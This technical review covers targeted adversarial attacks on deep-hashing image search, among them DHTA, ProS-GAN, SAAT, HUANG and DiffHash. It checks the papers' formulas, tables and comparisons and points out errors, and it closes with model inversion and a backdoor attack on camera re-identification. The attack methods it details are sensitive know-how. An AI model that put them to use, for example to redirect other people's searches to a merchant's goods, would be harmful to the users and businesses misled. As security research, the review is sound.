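h = sign(f(x))

A deep hashing system forms an image's hash code from the signs of a network's outputs, so outputs of 2.1, 0.3, −1.4 and 0.8 give the code (+ + − +). The system computes the codes of all database images in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's code, counts the bits in which that code differs from each stored code (the Hamming distance), and lists the images from smallest distance to largest.

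Binary codes save storage and time. A 32-bit code takes 4 bytes, so the codes of 200,000 images fit into 0.8 MB, and a processor can compare two codes in a couple of operations. However, the distance between two 32-bit codes can take only 33 values, so many images tie in the ranking.

The Hamming distance d between two codes can also be computed from their dot product:

d(h, h′) = (K − h · h′) / 2

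Each matching bit adds 1 to the dot product and each differing bit subtracts 1, so h · h′ = K − 2d. For example, (+ + − +) and (+ − − +) have a dot product of 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, so their distance is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Attackers use this identity because the dot product, unlike a count of differing bits, has a gradient.

Most of the attacks below were tested on one or more of three hashing models, which differ mainly in how they learn their codes. DPSH (Li, Wang and Kang, 2015, *Feature Learning based Deep Supervised Hashing with Pairwise Labels*) learns from pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar. It models the probability that two images are similar as σ(½ h · h′), where h and h′ are the images' codes and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). For 32-bit codes, this probability is 0.98 if the codes differ in 12 bits, 0.5 if they differ in 16 and 0.02 if they differ in 20. Training fits these probabilities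 to the labels and penalises raw outputs far from +1 or −1.

*HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) also trains on pairs but gives more weight to similar pairs, which are much rarer than dissimilar ones. It replaces the sign function with a smooth function that becomes steeper in stages until the two are practically the same.

In *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (CSQ), Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2019) give every class a fixed code, called a hash centre, and train the network to map images of that class close to it, instead of training on pairs of images. They choose centres that differ in about half their bits. With four bits, (+ + + +), (+ − + −), (+ + − −) and (+ − − +) would work, since any two differ in exactly two bits.

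### Why classifier attacks do not carry over directly

A hashing model doesn't predict labels, so the attacker cannot compute the loss J(x′, y) that guides attacks on classifiers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* that an image only has to cross a decision boundary to fool a classifier, whereas in a targeted attack on a hashing model, its code has to land among the codes of the target category.

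An untargeted attack can work without labels by moving the image's hash code as far as possible from its original code. HAG, the first attack on deep hashing, works this way. A targeted attack needs a specific code to aim for, and the attacks described below differ mainly in how they choose it.

The sign function causes a second problem. If an output falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its bit remains +1. As Cao and colleagues explain, the gradient of the sign function is zero for every nonzero input and undefined at zero. Backpropagation multiplies by this zero, so no information about the pixels gets through. Attackers therefore replace the sign function with tanh(αz), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. Its gradient is

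α · (1 − tanh²(αz))

A small α lets the attack change outputs far from zero as well as those near it. With α = 1, the gradient for an output of 0.5 is about 80 times that for an output of 3, so the attack would hardly change the second output even if its bit were wrong. With α = 0.1, the two gradients differ by only 9%. However, a small α also rewards changes that do not affect the search, such as raising an output from −2 to −0.1, which leaves the bit at −1. Attacks therefore often start with α = 0.1 and increase it to 1.

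### Measuring success with t-MAP

Bai and colleagues introduced targeted mean average precision (t-MAP), which measures how highly images of the target category rank in the search results. For each query, it computes the share of results down to each target-category image that belong to that category, then averages these shares.

Suppose an attacker wants a search to return cats, and it returns five images with cats in positions 1, 3 and 5. The shares of cats among the results up to each of those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. If the three cats were in positions 3, 4 and 5, the shares would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, which average 0.48. t-MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries, usually given in percent. Ordinary MAP uses the same calculation but counts images that match the query's true label, so a successful attack lowers MAP and raises t-MAP.

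A t-MAP score means little without the score of the unaltered images, because even a randomly ordered list has an average precision close to the share of images that match. Bai and colleagues trained their ImageNet hashing model on 100 classes, and unaltered queries had a t-MAP of 1.4% with 32-bit codes. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with several labels each, the t-MAP was 36.0%. When images have several labels, the target is usually the full label set of another image, and a result counts as a match if it shares any of those labels, so many results match by chance.

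Bai and colleagues also added random noise within the attack's budget, which left t-MAP almost unchanged at 1.2% and 36.2%. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues list the t-MAP of five targeted attacks but give only the ordinary MAP for unaltered images, so readers can rank the attacks but cannot tell how much each one raised t-MAP.

### DHTA: a target code chosen by vote

The simplest target is the code of one random image from the target category. Bai and colleagues call this approach P2P, for "point-to-point". It works poorly if that image is unusual for its category. Their own attack, DHTA (deep hashing targeted attack), uses an anchor code, which sets each bit by majority vote over the codes of several images from the target category.

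For example, a bitwise majority vote over the codes (+ + − +), (+ − − +) and (+ + − −) gives the anchor code (+ + − +). Its distances from the three codes are 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If P2P used the second code instead, the distances would be 1, 0 and 2, for a total of 3. No code can have a smaller total than the anchor code, because each bit contributes separately to the total and the majority value minimizes that contribution.

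DHTA then moves the photograph's code towards the anchor code hₐ by solving

minimise −(1/K) · hₐ · tanh(α f(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

If the smoothed outputs for an image are 0.9, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and the anchor code is (+ + − +), the objective is −(0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5)/4 = −0.5. Only the second bit differs from the anchor code, and the attack corrects it by pushing its output above zero.

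DHTA's standard setting uses nine target images, a perturbation limit of about 8/255 and 2,000 iterations of projected gradient descent. The parameter α stays at 0.1 for the first half of the iterations and then rises in steps to 1. DHTA needs the hashing model's gradients and a few images of the target category, but no training of its own.

With 32-bit codes, DHTA raised t-MAP from 1.4% to 77.8% on ImageNet and from 36.0% to 85.7% on NUS-WIDE. The gain was much smaller on NUS-WIDE (50 points, against 76 on ImageNet). P2P reached 58.3% on ImageNet, so voting added almost 20 points.

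DHTA's t-MAP on ImageNet was also higher than the 62.7% MAP for unaltered photographs used to retrieve their own category. A likely reason is that the codes of ordinary photographs are often towards the edge of their category's cluster, while the anchor code is near its centre.

The attack also worked, though less well, for categories the hashing model had not seen in training. Bai and colleagues tested ten such ImageNet classes and reached a t-MAP of 54.1%. An attacker can therefore choose a target without knowing the model's training data.

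### ProS-GAN: a trained generator

DHTA solves a new optimisation problem for every photograph. In 2021, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, replaced this with a generator that they train once for each hashing model. Their attack, ProS-GAN, consists of three networks:

- PrototypeNet turns the target label into a code, called the prototype code, and a set of features that describe the label.
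- The generator takes the photograph and these features and outputs the adversarial example.
- The discriminator tries to tell altered images from real ones and also predicts their labels.

PrototypeNet is trained much like DPSH. Its loss pulls the prototype code towards the codes of images that share a label with the target and pushes it away from the codes of all other images. The anchor code is not pushed away from other categories, so it can end up close to their codes.

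The generator's loss has three parts. One measures how far the image's code is from the prototype code, one penalises pixel changes, and one rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the target label.

Wang and colleagues tested ProS-GAN against a DPSH model on three multi-label photo datasets. The table gives t-MAP in percent for 32-bit codes. In two rows, the query is the target code itself instead of an image.

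| Query | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 63.5 | 55.7 | 42.7 |
| DHTA image | 88.4 | 75.7 | 63.2 |
| Anchor code alone | 88.7 | 78.4 | 64.4 |
| ProS-GAN image | 91.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 |
| Prototype code alone | 92.9 | 81.3 | 71.9 |

With gradient access, both attacks come within about 3 points of the t-MAP their target codes allow, so DHTA could gain little from better optimisation of the image. ProS-GAN's advantage comes mainly from a better target code, most clearly on MS-COCO. The set-up also affects t-MAP. Unaltered NUS-WIDE images scored 55.7% here, where Wang and colleagues counted the whole database, but 36.0% in the DHTA paper, which counted only the first 5,000 results.

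ProS-GAN takes about 0.005 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 to 10 seconds for DHTA. This gap overstates the speed advantage of a generator, because DHTA's standard 2,000 iterations are more than it needs. When Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps of I-FGSM towards the anchor code, each image took less than 0.3 seconds and t-MAP was slightly higher than with DHTA's standard setting. However, the average pixel change was three to four times as large as with that setting, and also larger than ProS-GAN's.

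ProS-GAN generates adversarial images quickly, but it must first be trained for 100 epochs on thousands of labelled images. The attacker needs gradients from the hashing model during this training, but not afterwards. To attack a new hashing model, the attacker has to train the generator again.

That training does not always succeed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues retested ProS-GAN on DPH, another hashing model. On FLICKR-25K, its t-MAP varied between 62% and 87% depending on code length, while DHTA's stayed between 83% and 84%. On MS-COCO with 32 bits, ProS-GAN reached only 33.3%, compared with 53.4% for DHTA. They attribute this to ProS-GAN's sensitivity to its settings and to PrototypeNet's difficulty with data with many labels.

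### Other ways to choose the target

*Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), by much of the same team, introduces THA, which also trains a PrototypeNet on labelled data and then minimises the distance between the altered image's code and the prototype code. In the retest by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, THA clearly beat DHTA on FLICKR-25K but scored 37.6% against DHTA's 52.3% on MS-COCO with 64 bits, so a learned target code is not always better than one chosen by vote.

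Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, whose main aim was a defence, found a formula that gives a similar code without training a network:

b = sign(weighted sum of matching codes − weighted sum of non-matching codes)

When each image has one label, the two sums are averages. Suppose a bit averages +0.2 among images of the target category and +0.6 among all others. DHTA's vote would set it to +1. The formula gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and sets it to −1, because +1 is more typical of the other categories. This attack, SAAT, needs the labels and codes of the training images but only 100 iterations per photograph. With 32-bit codes, it reached 58.0% on MS-COCO, the best result of the five attacks in the retest.

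None of the three hashing designs offers much protection against SAAT's untargeted version. On NUS-WIDE, it cut MAP from 82.0% to 9.7% for DPSH, from 81.9% to 6.2% for HashNet and from 80.7% to 5.9% for CSQ, all built on the VGG-11 network.

PTA, from 2023, optimises average precision directly instead of using a target code. An image's position in the results is one plus the number of images closer to the query. This count has no useful gradient, so PTA replaces it with a smooth approximation, and it uses only a small part of the database to keep the calculation manageable. PTA can also target a single label, while earlier attacks usually targeted all the labels of a random image. *DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes PTA as the only one of these attacks that relies on neither representative codes nor labels. But the attacker must still know which images count as matches to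 compute average precision.

### Limits that led to diffusion models

Two papers that apply diffusion models to deep hashing give different reasons for doing so. Liu and colleagues object to the earlier attacks' dependence on labels, which may be scarce, and to the resources needed for training. They also mention that the sign function blocks the gradient and that rounding outputs to bits introduces errors. These two reasons are weaker, because tanh already lets the gradient through, and the results above show that the remaining rounding error barely weakens the attack when the attacker has the model. Working in a diffusion latent also doesn't remove the sign function, since the search engine still has to turn the finished image into bits.

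In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) criticize earlier attacks for poor robustness in black-box settings, inferior image quality and slow generation. The criticism about speed applies to DHTA but not to ProS-GAN.

DHTA transfers poorly to black-box models. Wang and colleagues made DHTA images on a hashing model built on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and tested them on models with other architectures, all with 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE. The images raised t-MAP by 17.4 points on AlexNet but only 1.3 on VGG-11, and lowered it by 0.7 on ResNet-18. Images from ProS-GAN, which uses a trained generator, raised it by 23.6, 10.3 and 9.8 points on the same three models. ProS-GAN therefore transferred much better than DHTA, but still lost more than half its effect on the other two architectures.

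Attacks transfer much more easily between code lengths than between the networks that extract the features. DHTA images made for a 32-bit AlexNet model raised t-MAP by 14.2 points on a 12-bit version.

*Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) argues that people overestimate how robust hashing models are because there has been too little work on targeted black-box attacks. Its attack also uses a GAN. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You To See*, studied black-box transfer attacks in which the attacker plants altered images in the database so that other people's searches return them. Someone who can upload pictures to a site may be able to do this without controlling anyone's query, but the images still have to fool a hashing model that the attacker has never seen.

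## Diffusion attacks on deep hashing retrieval

Two attacks published in 2025 apply diffusion models to deep hashing. HUANG, which Huang and Shen presented at the AAAI conference, adapts classifier guidance by shifting each denoising step so that the image's hash code moves towards a target. DiffHash, which Liu and colleagues published in September, changes a photograph's latent, much as DiffAttack does, and takes its target from a written description. Both papers report higher t-MAP than earlier attacks, but both contain errors and gaps that make the size of the improvement hard to establish.

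### How HUANG works

Huang and Shen switched to diffusion because their previous attack, EmbSTar, was unstable and had difficulty converging. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation resembles noise, which diffusion models handle well.

HUANG first uses a network called Target Fusion to combine a target label and a target image into a vector f, the "target semantics". A second network, Target Adaptation, maps f back to a label and to a prototype code. Training pulls this code towards the hashing model's codes for images that share a label with the target and pushes it away from the codes for all other images. ProS-GAN's PrototypeNet learns in much the same way, but from the label alone.

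HUANG then makes the adversarial example as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph x up to step T.
2. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the ordinary reverse step.
3. Compute a gradient g that moves the noisy image's hash code towards the target image's code, and its Target Fusion features towards f.
4. Compute the residual r = xₜ − x, the difference between the current noisy image and the photograph.
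5. Draw xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with variance σ² and mean μ + s · σ² · g − σ · r. Return to step 2 until the image is finished.

Without the last term, this is classifier guidance with a hashing model in place of the classifier. The last term uses the residual r to pull the image back towards the original. The pixel in the earlier guidance example has mean 0.30, variance 0.04 and gradient 2, so guidance at scale 1 moves its mean to 0.38. If the pixel is currently 0.40 and was 0.20 in the photograph, r is 0.20, and the residual term lowers the mean by 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, to 0.34.

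This pull recurs at every step, so its effect compounds. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and T = 100, the pull alone would shrink a change made in the first reverse step to about 5% of its size by the end. Most of the change that remains therefore probably comes from the last steps.

The second stage does not use the prototype code, which can help only indirectly, by shaping f during training. The gradient instead points toward the code of one target image, as in P2P, the simple method that DHTA improved on by voting across the codes of several images.

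### Sign errors in the formulas

The published formula for g would steer the hash code the wrong way. Huang and Shen measure the distance between the target image's code h\* and the current code h as

D = 1 − (1/K) · h\* · h

D is 0 for identical codes and 2 for opposite ones. For the target (+ + − +) and the current code (+ − − +), the dot product is 2 and D is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The paper then makes the probability of success proportional to exp(s · D) and adds the gradient of D to the mean. With s = 1, the current code gets a weight of 1.65 and a perfect match gets 1, so the attack would favour codes far from the target.

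Wang and colleagues used the same expression in ProS-GAN, but as a loss to minimise. The HUANG poster repeats the formula with the same sign. The loss for the prototype code has a similar problem. It equals the log-probability that DPSH assigns to the correct similarities. Training should maximise this term, but the paper adds it to a loss that training minimises.

These are probably mistakes in the write-up, not in the code. Removing the hash-code term lowered t-MAP by 16 points, but if the term pushed images away from the target, removing it should have raised t-MAP. The formula also uses finished hash codes, and the sign function blocks their gradient, so the code must use a smooth substitute such as tanh. An implementation that follows the paper literally will not reproduce its results.

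### HUANG's results

Huang and Shen attacked DPSH, HashNet and CSQ models on three multi-label photo datasets. The table gives t-MAP in percent for DPSH with 32-bit codes.

| Query | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 55.91 | 46.39 | 35.61 |
| DHTA | 57.21 | 48.42 | 39.49 |
| ProS-GAN | 58.17 | 48.87 | 42.62 |
| PTA | 62.55 | 46.16 | 43.05 |
| SAAT | 63.07 | 51.28 | 45.68 |
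| HUANG | 78.15 | 63.49 | 55.90 |

HUANG raised t-MAP by 17 to 22 points over unaltered photographs, and SAAT, the next best attack, by 5 to 10. Averaged over all datasets and code lengths, HUANG's lead over SAAT was 11.7 points on DPSH, 10.5 on CSQ and 9.1 on HashNet. (The paper's text gives 19.67 for HashNet, which is close to the relative increase and not to the difference in points.)

The images also stayed fairly close to the originals. On FLICKR-25K, the root-mean-square pixel change was 1.29% of the pixel range, compared with 2.38% for ProS-GAN and 0.69% for DHTA. Huang and Shen set a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 3.1% of the range, but their algorithm has no step that enforces it, so some pixels could exceed the budget even with an average change of 1.29%.

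Adding more noise at the start lowered image quality, as in the latent attacks. (Higher SSIM, a similarity score, means better quality, although the paper states the reverse.) The attack worked best at an intermediate noise level. Too little noise left it too few steps to change the image, and too much interfered with the adversarial changes.

The ablation removed one component at a time, again on DPSH with 32-bit codes.

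| Version | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HUANG | 78.15 | 63.49 | 55.90 |
| Without Target Adaptation | 75.40 | 62.85 | 54.16 |
| Without Target Fusion | 72.55 | 60.14 | 52.97 |
| Without the residual | 69.42 | 57.88 | 47.28 |
| Without the target semantics | 65.85 | 54.72 | 45.77 |
| Without the hash-code term | 61.74 | 50.06 | 41.52 |

The hash-code term matters most, and without it HUANG does slightly worse than SAAT. Removing the residual also lowered t-MAP by 6 to 9 points, which is surprising because the residual is meant to keep the image close to the original, and removing it should give the attack more freedom. Huang and Shen attribute the residual's benefit to the "dynamic interplay" between adding perturbations and removing noise. A simpler possibility is that they clipped the finished images to the 8/255 budget, which would remove more of the attack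 from images that had strayed further. Another is that the hashing model's gradients become less reliable as the image moves away from natural photographs. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Code lengths and preprocessing

HUANG's transfer tests vary only the code length. On FLICKR-25K, HUANG's images made for a 32-bit DPSH model raised t-MAP by 22.2 points on that model, 13.6 on a 16-bit model and 15.5 on a 64-bit model. SAAT's images raised it by 7.2, 3.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. On NUS-WIDE, SAAT's images made for a 64-bit model had a t-MAP of 41.72% on the 16-bit model, below the 46.32% for unaltered photographs, while HUANG's had 59.15%.

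HUANG clearly does better than SAAT here, but transfer between code lengths is easy. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, even DHTA kept almost 90% of its effect on average when only the code length changed. Huang and Shen did not test transfer between architectures.

They also tested three defences. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing reduces the precision of the image, and randomized smoothing adds random noise and combines the model's outputs. According to the paper, HUANG's t-MAP dropped only slightly under each defence, while the t-MAP of earlier attacks dropped significantly, most under smoothing. The results appear only in a bar chart.

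The comparison with earlier attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because those attacks had raised t-MAP by only 1 to 7 points on FLICKR-25K with 32-bit codes, which left little for a defence to undo. A drop larger than that gain would mean the defence had made the search itself worse. The chart has no bars for unaltered photographs under each defence, so readers can't check whether this happened. HUANG's own small drop is better evidence, because its attack had raised t-MAP by more than 20 points.

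### Is HUANG a black-box attack?

Huang and Shen present HUANG as an attack for black-box settings, but their algorithm takes gradients through a hashing model at every denoising step. In the first stage, the "targeted model" itself supplies the codes for training. Huang and Shen do not name a surrogate model.

The code-length table supports the suspicion that the attack used the target model. When the model used to make the images and the tested model have the same code length, the table's scores are identical to the main results. The main results therefore also come from matching code lengths, and nothing in the paper indicates that the two models were different.

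The scores for the earlier attacks, however, look like black-box results. With gradient access to a DPSH model, Wang and colleagues raised t-MAP on FLICKR-25K by 24.9 points with DHTA and 27.6 with ProS-GAN. In the HUANG paper, the same attacks on the same type of model gained only 1.3 and 2.3 points. A one-step version of DHTA reached 80.18% in the ProS-GAN paper but 51.34% in the HUANG paper, which is below the score for unaltered photographs. Yuan and colleagues measured 88.90% for SAAT with full access to a DPH model, compared with 63.07% in the HUANG paper. Differences in hashing models and target labels can explain some of these gaps, but probably not a loss of more than nine tenths of an attack's effect.

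The paper does not name the models used to make each set of images, so its results can be interpreted in two ways. If all the attacks, including HUANG, used an unnamed surrogate, HUANG is a large advance in transfer to unseen models. If only HUANG had the target model's gradients, the comparison is unfair, and its 22-point gain is smaller than the gains DHTA and ProS-GAN achieved with the same access.

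Huang and Shen cite *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* but do not compare HUANG with it. That paper's GAN attack was designed for black-box transfer, so it would have been a more demanding baseline.

### How DiffHash works

Liu and colleagues give the example of a dishonest online merchant who alters a competitor's product photographs so that searches lead to the merchant's own goods. The merchant may have pictures of those goods but no labels that match the search engine's categories. DiffHash therefore describes the target in words:

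1. A language model that accepts images, such as Fuyu-8B, writes descriptions of the target image. Liu and colleagues discard any that match the image poorly according to CLIP.
2. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns a description into a vector, which a small network called HashAlignNet maps to a target vector b with one number per bit of the hash code.
3. DDIM inversion turns the photograph to be altered into a noisy latent.
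4. The attack alternates between taking a denoising step and changing the latent to bring its hash code closer to b.
5. The decoder turns the final latent into an image.

HashAlignNet has three fully connected layers and learns from 5,000 images per dataset. For each image, the hashing model supplies features and a hash code h, and training reduces three losses. One aligns the direction of the text features with that of the image features. The other two act on b:

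L_quantisation = ‖ |b| − 1 ‖₂ and L_Hamming = ‖b − h‖₁

The quantisation loss pushes each number towards +1 or −1, and the Hamming loss pushes it towards whichever of the two is correct. Suppose b is (0.9, −0.8, −0.4, 0.7) and h is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The four numbers differ from their bits by 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so the Hamming loss is 1.2. If the third bit of h were +1, that difference would be 1.4 and the Hamming loss would rise to 2.0. The quantisation loss would stay at 0.71 because it does not depend on signs.

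This removes the need for labels, but the attacker still needs access to the hashing model to obtain codes and internal features for thousands of images. Ordinary search engines do not give users either of these.

### What DiffHash optimises

The attack on the latent reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 15 · L_attack + 1 · L_reconstruction + 8 · L_attention

The attack loss compares the latent's code with b in several ways, including a penalty when their dot product falls below a set margin. With four-bit codes and a margin of 3, a perfect match gives a dot product of 4 and no penalty, while one wrong bit gives a dot product of 2 and a penalty of 1. The reconstruction loss keeps the latent close to its starting value and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring positions.

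The attention loss is the variance of the cross-attention maps for a description of the original photograph. Liu and colleagues minimise it to keep the diffusion model's attention on the regions that the text describes. DiffAttack minimises almost the same quantity for the opposite reason, to flatten the maps. DiffAttack's explanation fits the formula better, because lowering the variance makes the maps more uniform. The ablation also supports this explanation, since adding the loss to the other two raised t-MAP from 59.45% to 82.10%. The loss probably helps by weakening the original content, which competes with the target in the search.

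DiffHash makes only small changes to the latent. It runs 30 iterations of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, so it can move each latent value by about 0.03 in total, a tenth of the limit for DiffAttack. It sets no explicit limit on pixel changes.

It is unclear whether these updates require gradients from the hashing model. The equation for the attack loss includes the hashing model, but the algorithm computes the latent's code with HashAlignNet. If the algorithm is right, the attacker avoids the sign function, because HashAlignNet outputs continuous numbers. However, HashAlignNet was trained on text vectors, which differ from image latents in size and meaning, so the algorithm appears to omit a step. If the equation is right, the attack still needs a smooth substitute for the sign function, as earlier attacks did.

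### DiffHash's results on different hashing models

Liu and colleagues used hashing models built on ResNet-50 and counted the first 5,000 search results. The table gives t-MAP in percent for 32-bit codes, first for unaltered photographs and then for DiffHash.

| Hashing model | NUS-WIDE | FLICKR-25K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQ | 26.70 → 79.97 | 42.82 → 62.67 | 21.69 → 59.42 |
| DPH | 54.03 → 61.11 | 38.81 → 57.04 | 17.35 → 60.17 |
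| HashNet | 61.98 → 64.21 | 43.06 → 60.49 | 24.11 → 53.39 |
| DPSH | 65.34 → 67.19 | 47.70 → 59.09 | 29.59 → 52.22 |

DiffHash had the highest t-MAP of the seven attacks in ten of these twelve tests. THA beat it on DPSH with NUS-WIDE (71.25%), and PTA beat it on DPSH with FLICKR-25K (62.55%). On CSQ, the main test, DiffHash led the next best attack by 4.2 points on NUS-WIDE, 1.5 on FLICKR-25K and 3.7 on MS-COCO. With 16-bit codes, PTA beat DiffHash on NUS-WIDE and THA beat it on FLICKR-25K.

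The paper emphasises that DiffHash scores around 60% across hashing models. On NUS-WIDE, however, unaltered photographs already score almost as high on HashNet and DPSH, so the attack adds only about 2 points on those models, compared with 53 on CSQ.

The scores for unaltered photographs may be wrong. On both HashNet and DPSH, four of the seven attacks scored lower than unaltered photographs on NUS-WIDE. DHTA, for example, scored 57.43% on DPSH, against 65.34% without an attack. Attacks that optimise directly towards the target should not make the search return fewer target images, unless they ran on a different model or the two sets of scores used different target labels. If the correct baseline is lower, DiffHash's real gain is larger than 2 points.

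Averages also hide differences between queries. Liu and colleagues report that more than 80% of NUS-WIDE queries scored above 90%. If this holds for 32-bit codes, where the average was 79.97%, the attack worked almost completely on most queries and largely failed on the rest. It cannot hold for 16-bit codes, where the average was 69.13%, because those high-scoring queries alone would bring the average above 72%.

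### Transfer between architectures

The DiffHash test that matters most to an attacker without access to the search engine's model uses hashing models built on other networks. The table gives t-MAP in percent for five of the attacks.

| Query | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 8.55 | 7.71 | 6.74 | 8.65 |
| DHTA | 11.09 | 12.16 | 10.70 | 12.11 |
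| ProS-GAN | 49.12 | 42.21 | 45.24 | 43.36 |
| PTA | 48.58 | 45.34 | 45.48 | 42.19 |
| HUANG | 34.13 | 51.37 | 49.28 | 50.46 |
| DiffHash | 65.34 | 67.34 | 61.13 | 62.24 |

DiffHash outperforms the next best attack on every network, usually by 12 to 16 points. DHTA barely transfers, as in earlier tests. Taken at face value, these results are the best evidence that a diffusion attack transfers between hashing models.

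The table does not show that diffusion is the reason. Averaged over these networks and a fifth, listed as ResNet-10, HUANG and PTA both scored 45.6% and ProS-GAN scored 45.0%, although PTA uses no generative model and ProS-GAN uses a GAN. HUANG also did worst on ResNet-18, which is odd. If all the attacks used ResNet-50 to make their images, as in the rest of the paper, they should transfer best to a smaller network of the same family.

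Liu and colleagues also do not name the dataset, and the scores before any attack, about 8%, are far below the 17% to 65% in their other tests. They compared DiffHash with attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, but DiffHash's algorithm does not enforce any pixel limit. Larger changes usually transfer better, so some of DiffHash's lead may come from a stronger perturbation. The paper compares the images' appearance only through sample pictures, without LPIPS scores or human judges.

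Drift could also inflate the results, and neither paper tests for this. If an attack adds a visible boat to a street scene, a search that returns boats is working correctly. These datasets allow several labels per image, so the added object does not have to replace the original one.

### What the text contributes

The ablation gives the following t-MAP scores in percent.

| Losses in use | With HashAlignNet | Without HashAlignNet |
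|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 42.35 | 12.63 |
| Attack and reconstruction | 59.45 | 11.79 |
| Attack and attention | 66.80 | 14.11 |
| All three | 82.10 | 22.16 |
| Reconstruction and attention | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that HashAlignNet is essential, which is clearly true for this design because text vectors have no relation to hash bits until a network learns one. Without it, the attack has no meaningful code to target. Liu and colleagues did not test whether text is a better source for the target than images or labels, which would require running the same attack on the latent with DHTA's anchor code or SAAT's formula in place of b. Their explanation for the good results, that descriptions capture more meaning than labels, therefore remains a hypothesis.

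Like HUANG's residual, the reconstruction loss unexpectedly strengthens the attack. It keeps the latent close to the original, yet adding it to the attack loss raised t-MAP by 17 points. Perhaps both terms keep the image where the models' gradients remain useful.

The scores of zero also suggest that the test was unusual. Without the attack loss, DiffHash should roughly reproduce the photograph and score about as well as an unaltered query, but a t-MAP of exactly 0 means that no query returned any target image. The full attack's 82.10% is also higher than any score in the paper's main results. The ablation must have used different data or a different measure, so its numbers are comparable only with one another.

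### Identical scores in the two papers

Liu and colleagues included HUANG in their comparisons, which could have been its first independent test. But three of the scores they report for it with 32-bit codes match Huang and Shen's to two decimal places, even though the two papers' scores for unaltered photographs differ widely.

| Hashing model and dataset | HUANG, in both papers | Unaltered, HUANG paper | Unaltered, DiffHash paper |
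|---|---|---|---|
| HashNet, NUS-WIDE | 56.11 | 33.85 | 61.98 |
| DPSH, NUS-WIDE | 63.49 | 46.39 | 65.34 |
| CSQ, MS-COCO | 49.36 | 30.43 | 21.69 |

Three such matches among the 15 scores the papers share are very unlikely to be chance. Liu and colleagues probably took at least these three from the HUANG paper instead of measuring them. A t-MAP score means little outside the set-up that produced it. HUANG's 56.11% on HashNet is 22 points above the score for unaltered photographs in its own paper, but 6 points below that score in the DiffHash paper.

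The remaining 12 scores do not match, and some are much lower. On DPSH with FLICKR-25K, HUANG gained 22 points in its own paper and 9 in the DiffHash paper. If Liu and colleagues did rerun the attack there, this is weak evidence that HUANG depends heavily on its set-up. HUANG's algorithm does not work as printed, so without the original code they would also have had to guess how to correct it. DiffHash's lead over HUANG is therefore not well established, though its lead over several earlier attacks may be real.

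### Time and computing power

On NUS-WIDE, Liu and colleagues measured 19.52 seconds per image for DiffHash, 30.11 for HUANG and 0.06 for ProS-GAN, which first needed 36,031 seconds (about ten hours) of training. Huang and Shen say they compare generation times, but their table does not include any.

DiffHash avoids the ten hours of training that ProS-GAN needs but takes about 19.5 seconds longer per image. ProS-GAN therefore takes less total time, including training, for more than roughly 1,850 images. The NUS-WIDE test has 2,100 queries, so ProS-GAN finishes it first.

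Even this comparison favours DiffHash, because the paper does not list its training time. HashAlignNet needs training for each hashing model, and a language model first has to write five descriptions of each of the 5,000 training images. HUANG also trains two networks before its first attack. DiffHash uses 16.6 GB of graphics memory, slightly more than DiffAttack. Either diffusion attack is practical on a single high-end graphics card for an attacker who wants to alter a handful of photographs.

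### Other attacks on retrieval

As of December 2026, no independent replication of HUANG or DiffHash had been found, nor had any diffusion attack that makes adversarial examples for retrieval systems using continuous embeddings (lists of real numbers instead of bits).

The closest later work on hashing is *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct what the people in a hashing model's private training set look like. This attack threatens privacy but does not make the model misread an image. The method, DHMI, is still relevant because it works with real black-box access, where the attacker submits images and receives only hash codes.

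DHMI submits the attacker's own face photographs, clusters the resulting hash codes, and uses the cluster centres in place of the unknown people. It then labels images by their nearest centre and trains three surrogate classifiers on those labels. Gradients from these classifiers guide the last 100 denoising steps. With 64-bit codes on a dataset of celebrity faces, a separate face-recognition network matched 79.6% of the reconstructions to the right person, compared with 22.8% when the centres were random.

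A targeted attack on hashing also has to find a target code and obtain a gradient without access to the model. HUANG could in principle use surrogates trained this way, but the attacker would need many queries that return hash codes, as well as photographs similar to the private training data. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a different source of faces, accuracy on another dataset fell from 73.6% to 56.0%.

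For continuous embeddings, the closest diffusion attack targets person re-identification, which searches camera footage for the same person. *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to add realistic bags and hats to training pictures. A model trained on those pictures learns a hidden rule, called a backdoor. Wearing a real accessory later triggers the backdoor and lets the wearer evade tracking or pass as someone else. The attacker has to tamper with the training data, which adversarial examples do not require.

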